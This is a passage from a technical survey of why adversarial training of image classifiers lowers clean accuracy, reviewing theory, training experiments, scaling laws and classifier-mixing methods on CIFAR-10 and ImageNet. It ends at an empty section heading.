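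Reading the sign of the last number gives perfect clean accuracy, and this rule is easy to learn. But an attacker who can make changes of size up to δ can set that number to 0, so a robust classifier has to use the table. A classifier that has the full table withstands any change smaller than 1, but a learner can fill in only the corners that appear in its training data. In 23 dimensions there are about 4.2 million corners, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible tables, the learner's accuracy on the remaining corners is 50% when the last number is set to 0, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

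Prach and Lampert also proved that a number of examples exponential in the data's dimension, d, is always enough. If a classifier with an l-infinity margin of δ exists for data between 0 and 1, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples let a nearest-neighbour classifier reach 99% robust accuracy at half that margin. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and a margin of 0.106, that is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² pictures. Photographs fill a minute part of the space of possible pixel values, so the true requirement is surely far lower, but knowing only that the classes are separated doesn't give a useful limit on it.

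A network can also be too small to be robust. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is partly a reply to Yang and colleagues. It proves that roughly N × d weights are enough to robustly classify N separated training examples in d dimensions. But for some separated data, the number of weights needed for low robust error on new examples grows exponentially with d, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the perturbation budget is tiny. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the number grows exponentially with k instead. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close photographs come to them.

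### How many more examples robustness needs

The gap between ordinary and robust learning also appears in much simpler data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two round Gaussian clouds centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. At the upper end of that noise range, the number n needed for robustness to an l-infinity attack satisfies

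$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\ \le\ n\ \le\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues considered the best estimate of θ that anyone could make from the training data. With few examples, this estimate is cautious and all its coordinates are small. If none exceeds ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones, and the training data then offer no way to tell the two classes apart. More examples make the estimate larger, until the budget can no longer cancel it.

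*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, calls this difference the sample complexity gap. One explanation it covers, again for Gaussian data, is that an attack can only lower the signal-to-noise ratio, so robust learning needs at least as many examples as ordinary learning.

The size of the gap depends on the data and the network. If every input value is either +1 or −1, rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a task of this kind, one training example is enough for a classifier that rounds first, while linear classifiers need many more. When they added a similar step to real networks, it greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

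### Signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works well on the training images but much less well on the test images. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network labelled 93% of training images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 43.5% of test images. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to limit overfitting. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean test accuracy only from 84.5% to 84.7%. Their standard network had a clean test accuracy of 93.8%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained after dropout was added.

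Prach and Lampert tested the effect of dataset size by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 36/255. A single network design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the training loss, so the type of network was not the obstacle to either.

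Prach and Lampert also looked for easily attacked patterns like the last number in their hypercube task. They used principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a dataset by how much the images vary along them. When they removed the 512 strongest directions from CIFAR-10, only about 2% of the variance remained, but a standard network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 strongest directions contain 72% of the variance, but a network using only these reached about 43%. On a dataset with the 16 strongest directions and all those beyond the first 512, ordinary training gave 86% clean accuracy, but robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains weak patterns that are easy to learn and easy to attack. The experiment doesn't show whether the strong patterns lack the information needed to identify a picture or whether networks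 need more examples to extract it.

### Correct extra data can increase the clean error

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but it doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training causes mistakes on ordinary images that a standard network trained on the same pictures gets right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how this can happen even if a perfect model exists and every perturbed example has the correct label.

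They analysed linear regression without noise, in which the true value is a weighted sum of the inputs. When there are fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the learning algorithm returns the one with the smallest Euclidean length. Many sets of weights can also fit the training data of a large neural network, although the rule that determines which one training reaches is more complicated.

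Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose true value is 1. The shortest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). Adding a perturbed version of the example, (1, 1, 0), whose true value is also 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The shortest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong.

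The effect on clean error depends on which inputs tend to be large. Let the inputs be uncorrelated, with an average square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The clean error was 1 before the extra example and is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75 after it. For positive true weights θ₁ and θ₂ and average squares λ₁ and λ₂, the extra example increases the clean error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)\;>\;\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

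If both inputs had the same average square, the extra example could do no harm. It would also be harmless if the training data covered all three directions, because the learner would then find the true weights with or without it.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a smooth curve fitted to a staircase. A few points from the staircase lie nearly on a straight line, which predicts most new points well. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point forces the curve to become flat at every step. The curve then bends away from the staircase where there is little data.

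If this mechanism operates in image classifiers, more labelled data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the subsets grew. They conclude that the gap could disappear with infinite data. The trend at these sizes is consistent with that, but also with a gap that levels off above zero.

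### Robust self-training

The analysis also suggests remedying the drop in accuracy by keeping the robust model's predictions close to the standard model's on ordinary inputs. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness, does this with unlabelled images. A standard network learns from the labelled data and then labels a large unlabelled collection. A second network trains on both sets, with a loss function that covers clean and perturbed versions of the images.

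For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never has a higher clean error than the standard model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. In the example with three weights, the method gives (10/11, 1/11, 1). These weights satisfy the same constraint as before, but most of the change is now in the weight on the input that is usually small. The clean error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard model and 2.75 for the model trained on the perturbed example.

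On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled pictures from a larger collection and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack:

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
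| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training and TRADES. Its clean accuracy is fairly compared with that of ordinary self-training, which uses the same images. On that basis, the loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES. Extra data removed only about 40% of the loss in each case, so the guarantee for linear regression does not fully hold for these classifiers.

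### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very few examples, adversarial training can even lower robust accuracy, which it is meant to raise. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this for a linear classifier in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. In their data, the first number in each input is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and the rest are noise. The attacker can change only the first number, by less than r/2, so a classifier that uses that number's sign is always right.

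The learner has fewer examples than dimensions and chooses the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin around them. Adversarial training has the same effect as moving every example's first number, the useful one, towards zero before fitting. The classifier then relies less on that number and more on accidental patterns in the noise. Its weight on the first number is proportional to r minus twice the training budget, while its weight on the noise stays fixed. With r = 12 and a training budget of 4.5, the first number's relative weight falls to a quarter of its original value. The classifier changes its answer less often under attack, but it makes so many more errors on clean inputs that its robust error increases.

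Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. When an attacker could place a 2 × 2 pixel black square anywhere in a CIFAR-10 image, adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the data, but a lower one on larger subsets. In a task of telling water birds from land birds, adversarial training against lighting changes was harmful with fewer than about 200 training images.

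These attacks hide or weaken the object itself, whereas the usual l-infinity perturbations hardly change what a person sees. Adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset also clearly improves resistance to l-infinity perturbations. The result supports the general mechanism, in which robust training causes errors on clean images when data are scarce, but it doesn't explain the accuracy of the standard robust models.

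### Redefining robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the conflict to the training objective. They write the usual robust error in terms of the true class probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\bigr)\Bigr]\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot|x')\,\|\,q(\cdot|x')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

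The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The usual error compares the model's output on the perturbed image x′ with the true probabilities for the original image x. The self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares that output with the true probabilities for x′ itself.

Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.7, and a slightly altered version is a cat with probability 0.9. A model that gives these probabilities has a SCORE of zero on the pair, but its usual error is 0.15. The true probabilities therefore may not minimise the usual error, and training on that error favours outputs that are too uniform.

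SCORE removes the conflict in the strip example of Zhang and colleagues. When an attacker pushes a point into the next strip, its true label changes, and under SCORE a classifier is right to give the new label. This doesn't help with photographs, because the attack budget is kept small so that the true label stays the same. Pang and colleagues accept that assumption and point out that the two definitions then give the same results when counting wrong labels. Their redefinition changes the training loss but not measured robust accuracy, so the gap in the benchmark figures isn't an artefact of how testers define robustness.

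The true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can train on SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues proved that, if a distance metric replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual error by at most a constant that reflects how quickly the true probabilities change. In practice, they replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between probabilities. For a small network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with β fixed at 6, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 49.4%. Limiting the largest loss values raised both slightly further.

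In a larger network trained with a million generated images, switching to the squared loss at β = 6 raised clean accuracy from 85.97% to 86.64%. Lowering β to 3 raised it further to 88.61%, so the lower β accounts for about two of the 2.6 points gained. Robust accuracy rose from 60.73% to 61.04% with both changes. The change of loss helps, but most of the difference from standard networks remains, and Pang and colleagues attribute the rest to limited data.

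### Whether unlimited data would remove the loss

As the amount of data grows without limit, the loss of clean accuracy vanishes in the regression analysis of Raghunathan and colleagues, but Kumano's theorem shows that it settles at a fixed positive amount in Gaussian tasks with unequal variances. The two results are compatible because Raghunathan and colleagues assume that some model makes no errors with or without an attack, and no such model exists when the Gaussian clouds overlap. The results would conflict only if both were taken as descriptions of photographs.

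Even if photographs of different classes overlap somewhat, the permanent part of the loss could be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary with the lowest clean error and the boundary with the lowest robust error for two classes, with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They assumed that one class becomes clearly more likely than the other with distance from the clean boundary. Under this assumption, the robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the clean boundary if the clean boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. Only inputs between the two boundaries receive different labels, so when ε is small, the classifier with the lowest robust error loses little clean accuracy.

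The theorem is compatible with the trade-off that Dobriban and colleagues proved for a rare class. In their example, a budget of 0.5 moved the best threshold by 0.69, but the same formula gives a shift of only 0.04 for a budget of 0.05. The theorem does not apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because it requires continuous densities and that task's reliable feature takes only two values.

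Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it gives no guarantee for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each.

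## Training experiments: how large the accuracy loss is and what shrinks it

Theory does not settle how much of the accuracy loss on photographs is unavoidable, because that depends on properties of photographs that are hard to measure. Training experiments show how large the loss is in practice and which changes to the data, the network or the training objective reduce it.

### Clean accuracy as the training budget grows

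The clearest measurements come from training the same architecture several times and changing only the perturbation budget. MadryLab's 2019 software library, *robustness*, includes such measurements for a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. Each row below is for a separate network, trained against l2 perturbations and tested with 100 steps of PGD.

| Training budget (l2) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 |
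|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 7.34% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 81.19% | 62.13% | 20.66% |
| 0.5 | 90.83% | 82.31% | 70.11% | 40.22% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 75.53% | 68.61% | 52.61% |

Training at 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy at that budget from 7% to 81%. Larger training budgets add less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 9.2 points and adds 12.4 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 1.0, but it reduces robust accuracy at the two smaller budgets. A network trained for a strong attacker is therefore a poor choice against a weak one, even ignoring its errors on clean images. MadryLab trained every network with the settings used for ordinary training and expected that tuning them would raise the robust accuracies by a few points.

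The size of the loss also depends on the dataset. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 at five l-infinity budgets on three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They obtained these clean accuracies:

| Training budget (l-infinity) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
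|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.37% | 78.38% | 69.84% |
| 1/255 | 94.67% | 74.54% | 69.08% |
| 2/255 | 93.22% | 71.43% | 67.50% |
| 4/255 | 90.91% | 67.18% | 64.43% |
| 8/255 | 86.40% | 60.24% | 59.82% |

At 8/255, the accuracy loss was 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100. The difference fits the data-shortage explanation, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class, but its classes are also more alike, which could also contribute. With a smaller network (ResNet-18), the loss was about 2 points larger on both CIFAR datasets and about 1 point smaller on Tiny ImageNet.

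On the full ImageNet dataset, MadryLab's ResNet-50 has 76.13% clean accuracy after ordinary training, 62.42% after adversarial training at 4/255 and 47.91% after adversarial training at 8/255. Against attacks limited to 4/255, the two adversarially trained networks have almost the same accuracy, at 33.38% and 33.03%. Doubling the perturbation limit in training therefore lowered clean accuracy by 14.5 points without improving robustness at 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet.

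### Mixing clean and perturbed images

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training uses only perturbed images, which could by itself explain some of the errors on clean ones. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by leaving half of each CIFAR-10 training batch unperturbed. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Ordinary training reached 92.20% clean accuracy. At 4/255, adding clean images raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.2 points. Robust accuracy fell about as much as clean accuracy rose, so the absence of clean images from training is not the main cause of the trade-off.

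Hou and Liu went further and made the budget an input to the network. During training, they draw a budget at random, with zero more likely than the other values, perturb the images by that amount and give the network the same number. A small auxiliary network converts the number into a scale and a shift for each channel:

$$(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon)$$

Here F(x) is the output of a layer, and Γ and B are the adjustments for budget ε. The extra parts add 4.6% to the number of weights in a ResNet-18.

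On CIFAR-10, Hou and Liu report 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy at 8/255 for this network, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% after ordinary adversarial training. But the network takes the expected attack strength as an input, and the clean figure is for a setting of zero while the robust figure is for a setting of 8/255. A user who does not know whether someone has altered an image must choose one setting. Robust accuracy is 11.68% at the zero setting, and clean accuracy is 87.44% at the 8/255 setting.

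The second setting is still better than the baseline by 3.4 points on clean images and 2.1 points under 20-step PGD. The gain in robustness is not reliable on the larger WideResNet-28-10, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but 0.7 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 17.8 points lower on Tiny ImageNet.

### Rare and mislabelled training pictures

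Ordinary networks usually fit every training picture, including odd ones. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues inspected the training pictures that robust networks still got wrong. Some were mislabelled, and others were unusual but correctly labelled. Robust training cannot separate a rare kind of dog from a cat mislabelled "dog", so the network learns neither and misclassifies similar rare dogs in the test set.

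Sanyal and colleagues also proved that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to attack. Suppose the data form ten tight, equally common clusters, each from a single class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 5,300 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all the training labels misclassifies those examples. If the attacker's budget spans a cluster, the attacker can move any input in it to a mislabelled example. Photographs of one class rarely lie that close together, and Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised wrong labels alone would make them.

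Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured what the unusual pictures contribute. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network mislabelled them during training, then adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 with and without the pictures at the extremes of this ranking. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

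| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hardest fifth of the pictures raises clean accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by 1.6 points. A second experiment trained on only 10,000 pictures. Ordinary training on the hardest pictures gave nearly the same clean accuracy (77.60%) as training on the easiest (78.46%). Adversarial training on the easiest gave 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy, but on the hardest it gave only 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, and guessing would give 10%. An ordinary network can therefore learn a lot from pictures that are almost useless for training a robust one.

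Adversarial training could reach 100% accuracy under attack on the 5,000 hardest pictures when the full training set included them, but accuracy on them was close to zero when Lee and colleagues left them out. The network had memorised these pictures without learning a robust pattern that would identify them.

The same process may explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. In Lee and colleagues' runs, the fall began when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 100. The network also started to fit the hardest training images under attack at that point, while its accuracy on the easiest ones hardly changed.

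Memorising unusual pictures helps clean accuracy and harms robustness. When robust training fails to memorise them, as Sanyal and colleagues observed, it loses some clean accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the whole loss. The hardest fifth of the pictures added only 2.5 points, and the network trained on all 50,000 was still about 8 points less accurate on clean images than Hou and Liu's standard network of the same design.

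### Larger networks and generated images

A network may also be too small to be both accurate and robust, or may have been trained on too few images. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 allows some comparisons. The first three rows below come from one set of experiments, the next four from another, and the following two from a third. Robust accuracy is the best known figure at 8/255.

| Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
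|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | None | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million generated | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 1 million generated | 88.50% | 64.58% |
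| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Without extra images, the deeper of the two large networks had no higher clean accuracy than the other. Adding photographs to its training data raised its clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7 points. With a million generated images, clean accuracy rose with network size up to WideResNet-70-16, then stopped rising. Going from 1 million to 20 million generated images raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by 5 points, although the larger set also came from a better image generator.

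Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures in small steps. They usually learn from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and RobustBench does not count their output as extra data. The improvement therefore suggests that plain adversarial training fails to use much of the information in those pictures.

High clean accuracy alone doesn't show that a method has reduced the trade-off. RobustBench also lists a WideResNet-28-10, trained with 10 million generated images, whose clean accuracy of 93.69% is within one test image of that of the network in the last row. Its robust accuracy is 63.89%, almost 10 points lower than that network's.

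### A scaling law for adversarial training

The network in the last row comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Before training it, they estimated how the results depend on network size, the number of images and image quality. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, in more than 230 runs. The images came from seven generator settings and varied in quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match perfectly.

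They fitted the test loss with the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Both B′ and E′ depend on image quality. One of the best generators, with an FID of 1.76, gave an E′ of 0.56, and the formula predicts 0.48 for perfect images. The loss is the TRADES loss with β = 5.

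Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each update takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with about 3 in ordinary training, mainly because of the ten PGD steps. For a given amount of computation, the best results come from increasing the size of the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate, if the images are good.

By this rule, the previous record holder in the table above, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.25% to 93.11%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

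The final model was trained on 300 million different generated images, some of them more than once, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. It processed 500 million images in total. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, and training took more than 10²¹ operations. By the paper's formula, ordinary training of a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the robust model needed over 3,000 times as much computation.

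The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Coming close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The exact limit is uncertain because the formula is extrapolated to about a billion times the computation of the largest run. The prediction also assumes the same type of network and training method. It covers only robust accuracy, so whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy would disappear is unknown.

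### Pictures whose class the attack had changed

A limit of 90% could reflect a weakness of the training method or mean that some attacked pictures no longer show their original class. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

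People's average accuracy was about 25% lower on the 2,629 attacked pictures than on the originals. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for the networks. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the pictures often clearly showed an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

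The study is small, and its participants knew what it was about. The attack also targeted the network, so 90.46% does not estimate how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The close match with the scaling law could be partly a coincidence. But the finding that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows does not depend on the exact percentages.

This weakens the usual tests' assumption that changes within the budget leave the true label the same. It also limits what we can conclude from the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because the attack made some pictures look like another class without bringing them close to any real photograph of it.

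Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce invalid pictures. The network is then trained to give the original label to a picture that now shows another class, which could cause errors on unaltered pictures of that class.

### Changing the training loss

Some methods try to recover clean accuracy on the same data by correcting a specific fault in adversarial training. One suspected fault is an excessive margin, the distance between a picture and the network's decision boundary. To withstand a perturbation of 8/255, a network needs a margin of at least that size. If training pushes the boundary further than necessary, the boundary moves into the neighbouring class's region, and the network mislabels that class's unusual pictures. Helper-based adversarial training adds examples with deliberately wrong labels, which stop the boundary from moving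 too far.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question the common view that robust networks fail on pictures they have not learned well enough. They compared a network's logits before and after an attack. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the logits changed more on pictures where the perturbation caused an error than on the others, while in an adversarially trained one they changed less. Wang and Liu conclude that training has already made the network too insensitive to perturbations of these pictures, and that the decision boundary is in the wrong place. But a picture that starts close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, so the measurement doesn't show that insensitivity put the boundary there. Their method penalises uneven changes, so that a third of the perturbation should produce about a third of the change in the network's output.

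*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reduced the training perturbation only for pictures that a network labels correctly but mislabels when an attacker uses a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of all the other pictures greatly lowered robustness. Full-strength perturbation of pictures this close to the decision boundary thus seems to lower accuracy without improving robustness. The paper's method combines the weaker perturbation with a loss term that encourages consistent predictions on blends of two perturbed versions of the same picture.

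Lee and colleagues instead try to raise robust accuracy by limiting memorisation. A training label normally gives all the probability to one class. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, moves some of that probability to the other classes. It moves more for harder pictures, to reduce how much the network memorises them.

The table below shows how much some of these changes improved on a baseline with the same network design and number of extra images. It also includes the decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss, a 2024 revision of the term that compares a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The label smoothing figures come from Lee and colleagues, and the others from RobustBench's tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

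| Change to training | Dataset and network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, on PGD training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | None | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Label smoothing, on TRADES | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | None | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| Label smoothing, on robust self-training | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Helper examples | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 1 million generated | +3.3 | +0.4 |
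| Helper examples | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million generated | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Decoupled loss | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million generated | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Decoupled loss | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 50 million generated | +1.3 | +0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the gains are smaller with more data or a larger network. A new loss may partly compensate for a shortage of training images, which adding images also reduces. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, the improvement in clean accuracy is larger and remains after adding 50 million images.

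The 2025 and 2026 papers do not show that their methods' gains persist on the largest networks. Wang and Liu report improvements over four standard baselines and 12 recent methods, with networks up to WideResNet-34-10. Wang and colleagues report improvements over four baselines and 14 recent methods, with networks up to WideResNet-28-10, which is also the largest network that Lee and colleagues and Hou and Liu use. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues is several times larger than any of these.

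Judging small gains also requires careful baselines. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that slightly different settings, such as the strength of the penalty on large weights, can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5%, which is more than any gain in the table. Lee and colleagues' comparisons are more reliable in this respect than the leaderboard's because one team trained both networks.

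### How much of the loss remains

Hou and Liu's standard and adversarially trained networks differ by 9.0 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.1 on CIFAR-100. The best robust networks are much closer to the standard ones. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network reaches 93.68% clean accuracy, 1.7 points below the standard network. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 3.2 points below the standard network's. By this measure, better training has removed about four fifths of the loss on both datasets.

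This comparison favours the robust networks, which are larger and were trained on far more images. A standard network with the same advantages would also improve. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the accuracy of standard training on CIFAR-10 to 96.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on that dataset at about 100%, some 6 points above that of their own robust network.

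MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, which loses 13.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, is a baseline from 2019. Researchers have since adversarially trained much larger ImageNet networks, some on web-scale image collections, and raised both clean and robust accuracy well above that baseline. The perturbation budget used in training still matters on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 loses more clean accuracy than the one trained at 4/255.

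Robust accuracy has improved less than clean accuracy relative to what is possible. Even the record CIFAR-10 network fails under attack on about a fifth of the images it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

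## The mathematics of mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Combining two trained networks needs no further training and makes use of the standard network's high clean accuracy. For example, a standard ResNet-18 has 95.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a robust ResNet-18 has 83.53%. On at least 11.75% of all test images, therefore, the standard network is right and the robust one is wrong. A good combination would use the standard network's answer on those images without letting an attacker who can fool that network determine the final label.

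Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, proposed averaging the two networks' probabilities. For each class i, the mixed classifier computes

$$f_i(x)=\log\bigl((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\bigr)$$

where g_i is the standard network's probability for the class, h_i is the robust network's, and α is the mixing weight. The class with the largest value is the answer. The weight is the same for every image, although some later methods train a network to choose it image by image. A user can change it at any time without retraining.

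The logarithm does not change which class has the largest value. It lets the output serve as logits, because applying softmax to the logarithms of probabilities gives back the same probabilities. Most attacks are designed for models that output logits, and they apply softmax to that output. If the model output probabilities, softmax would in effect be applied twice, which can mask the gradients.

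### From locally biased smoothing to an average

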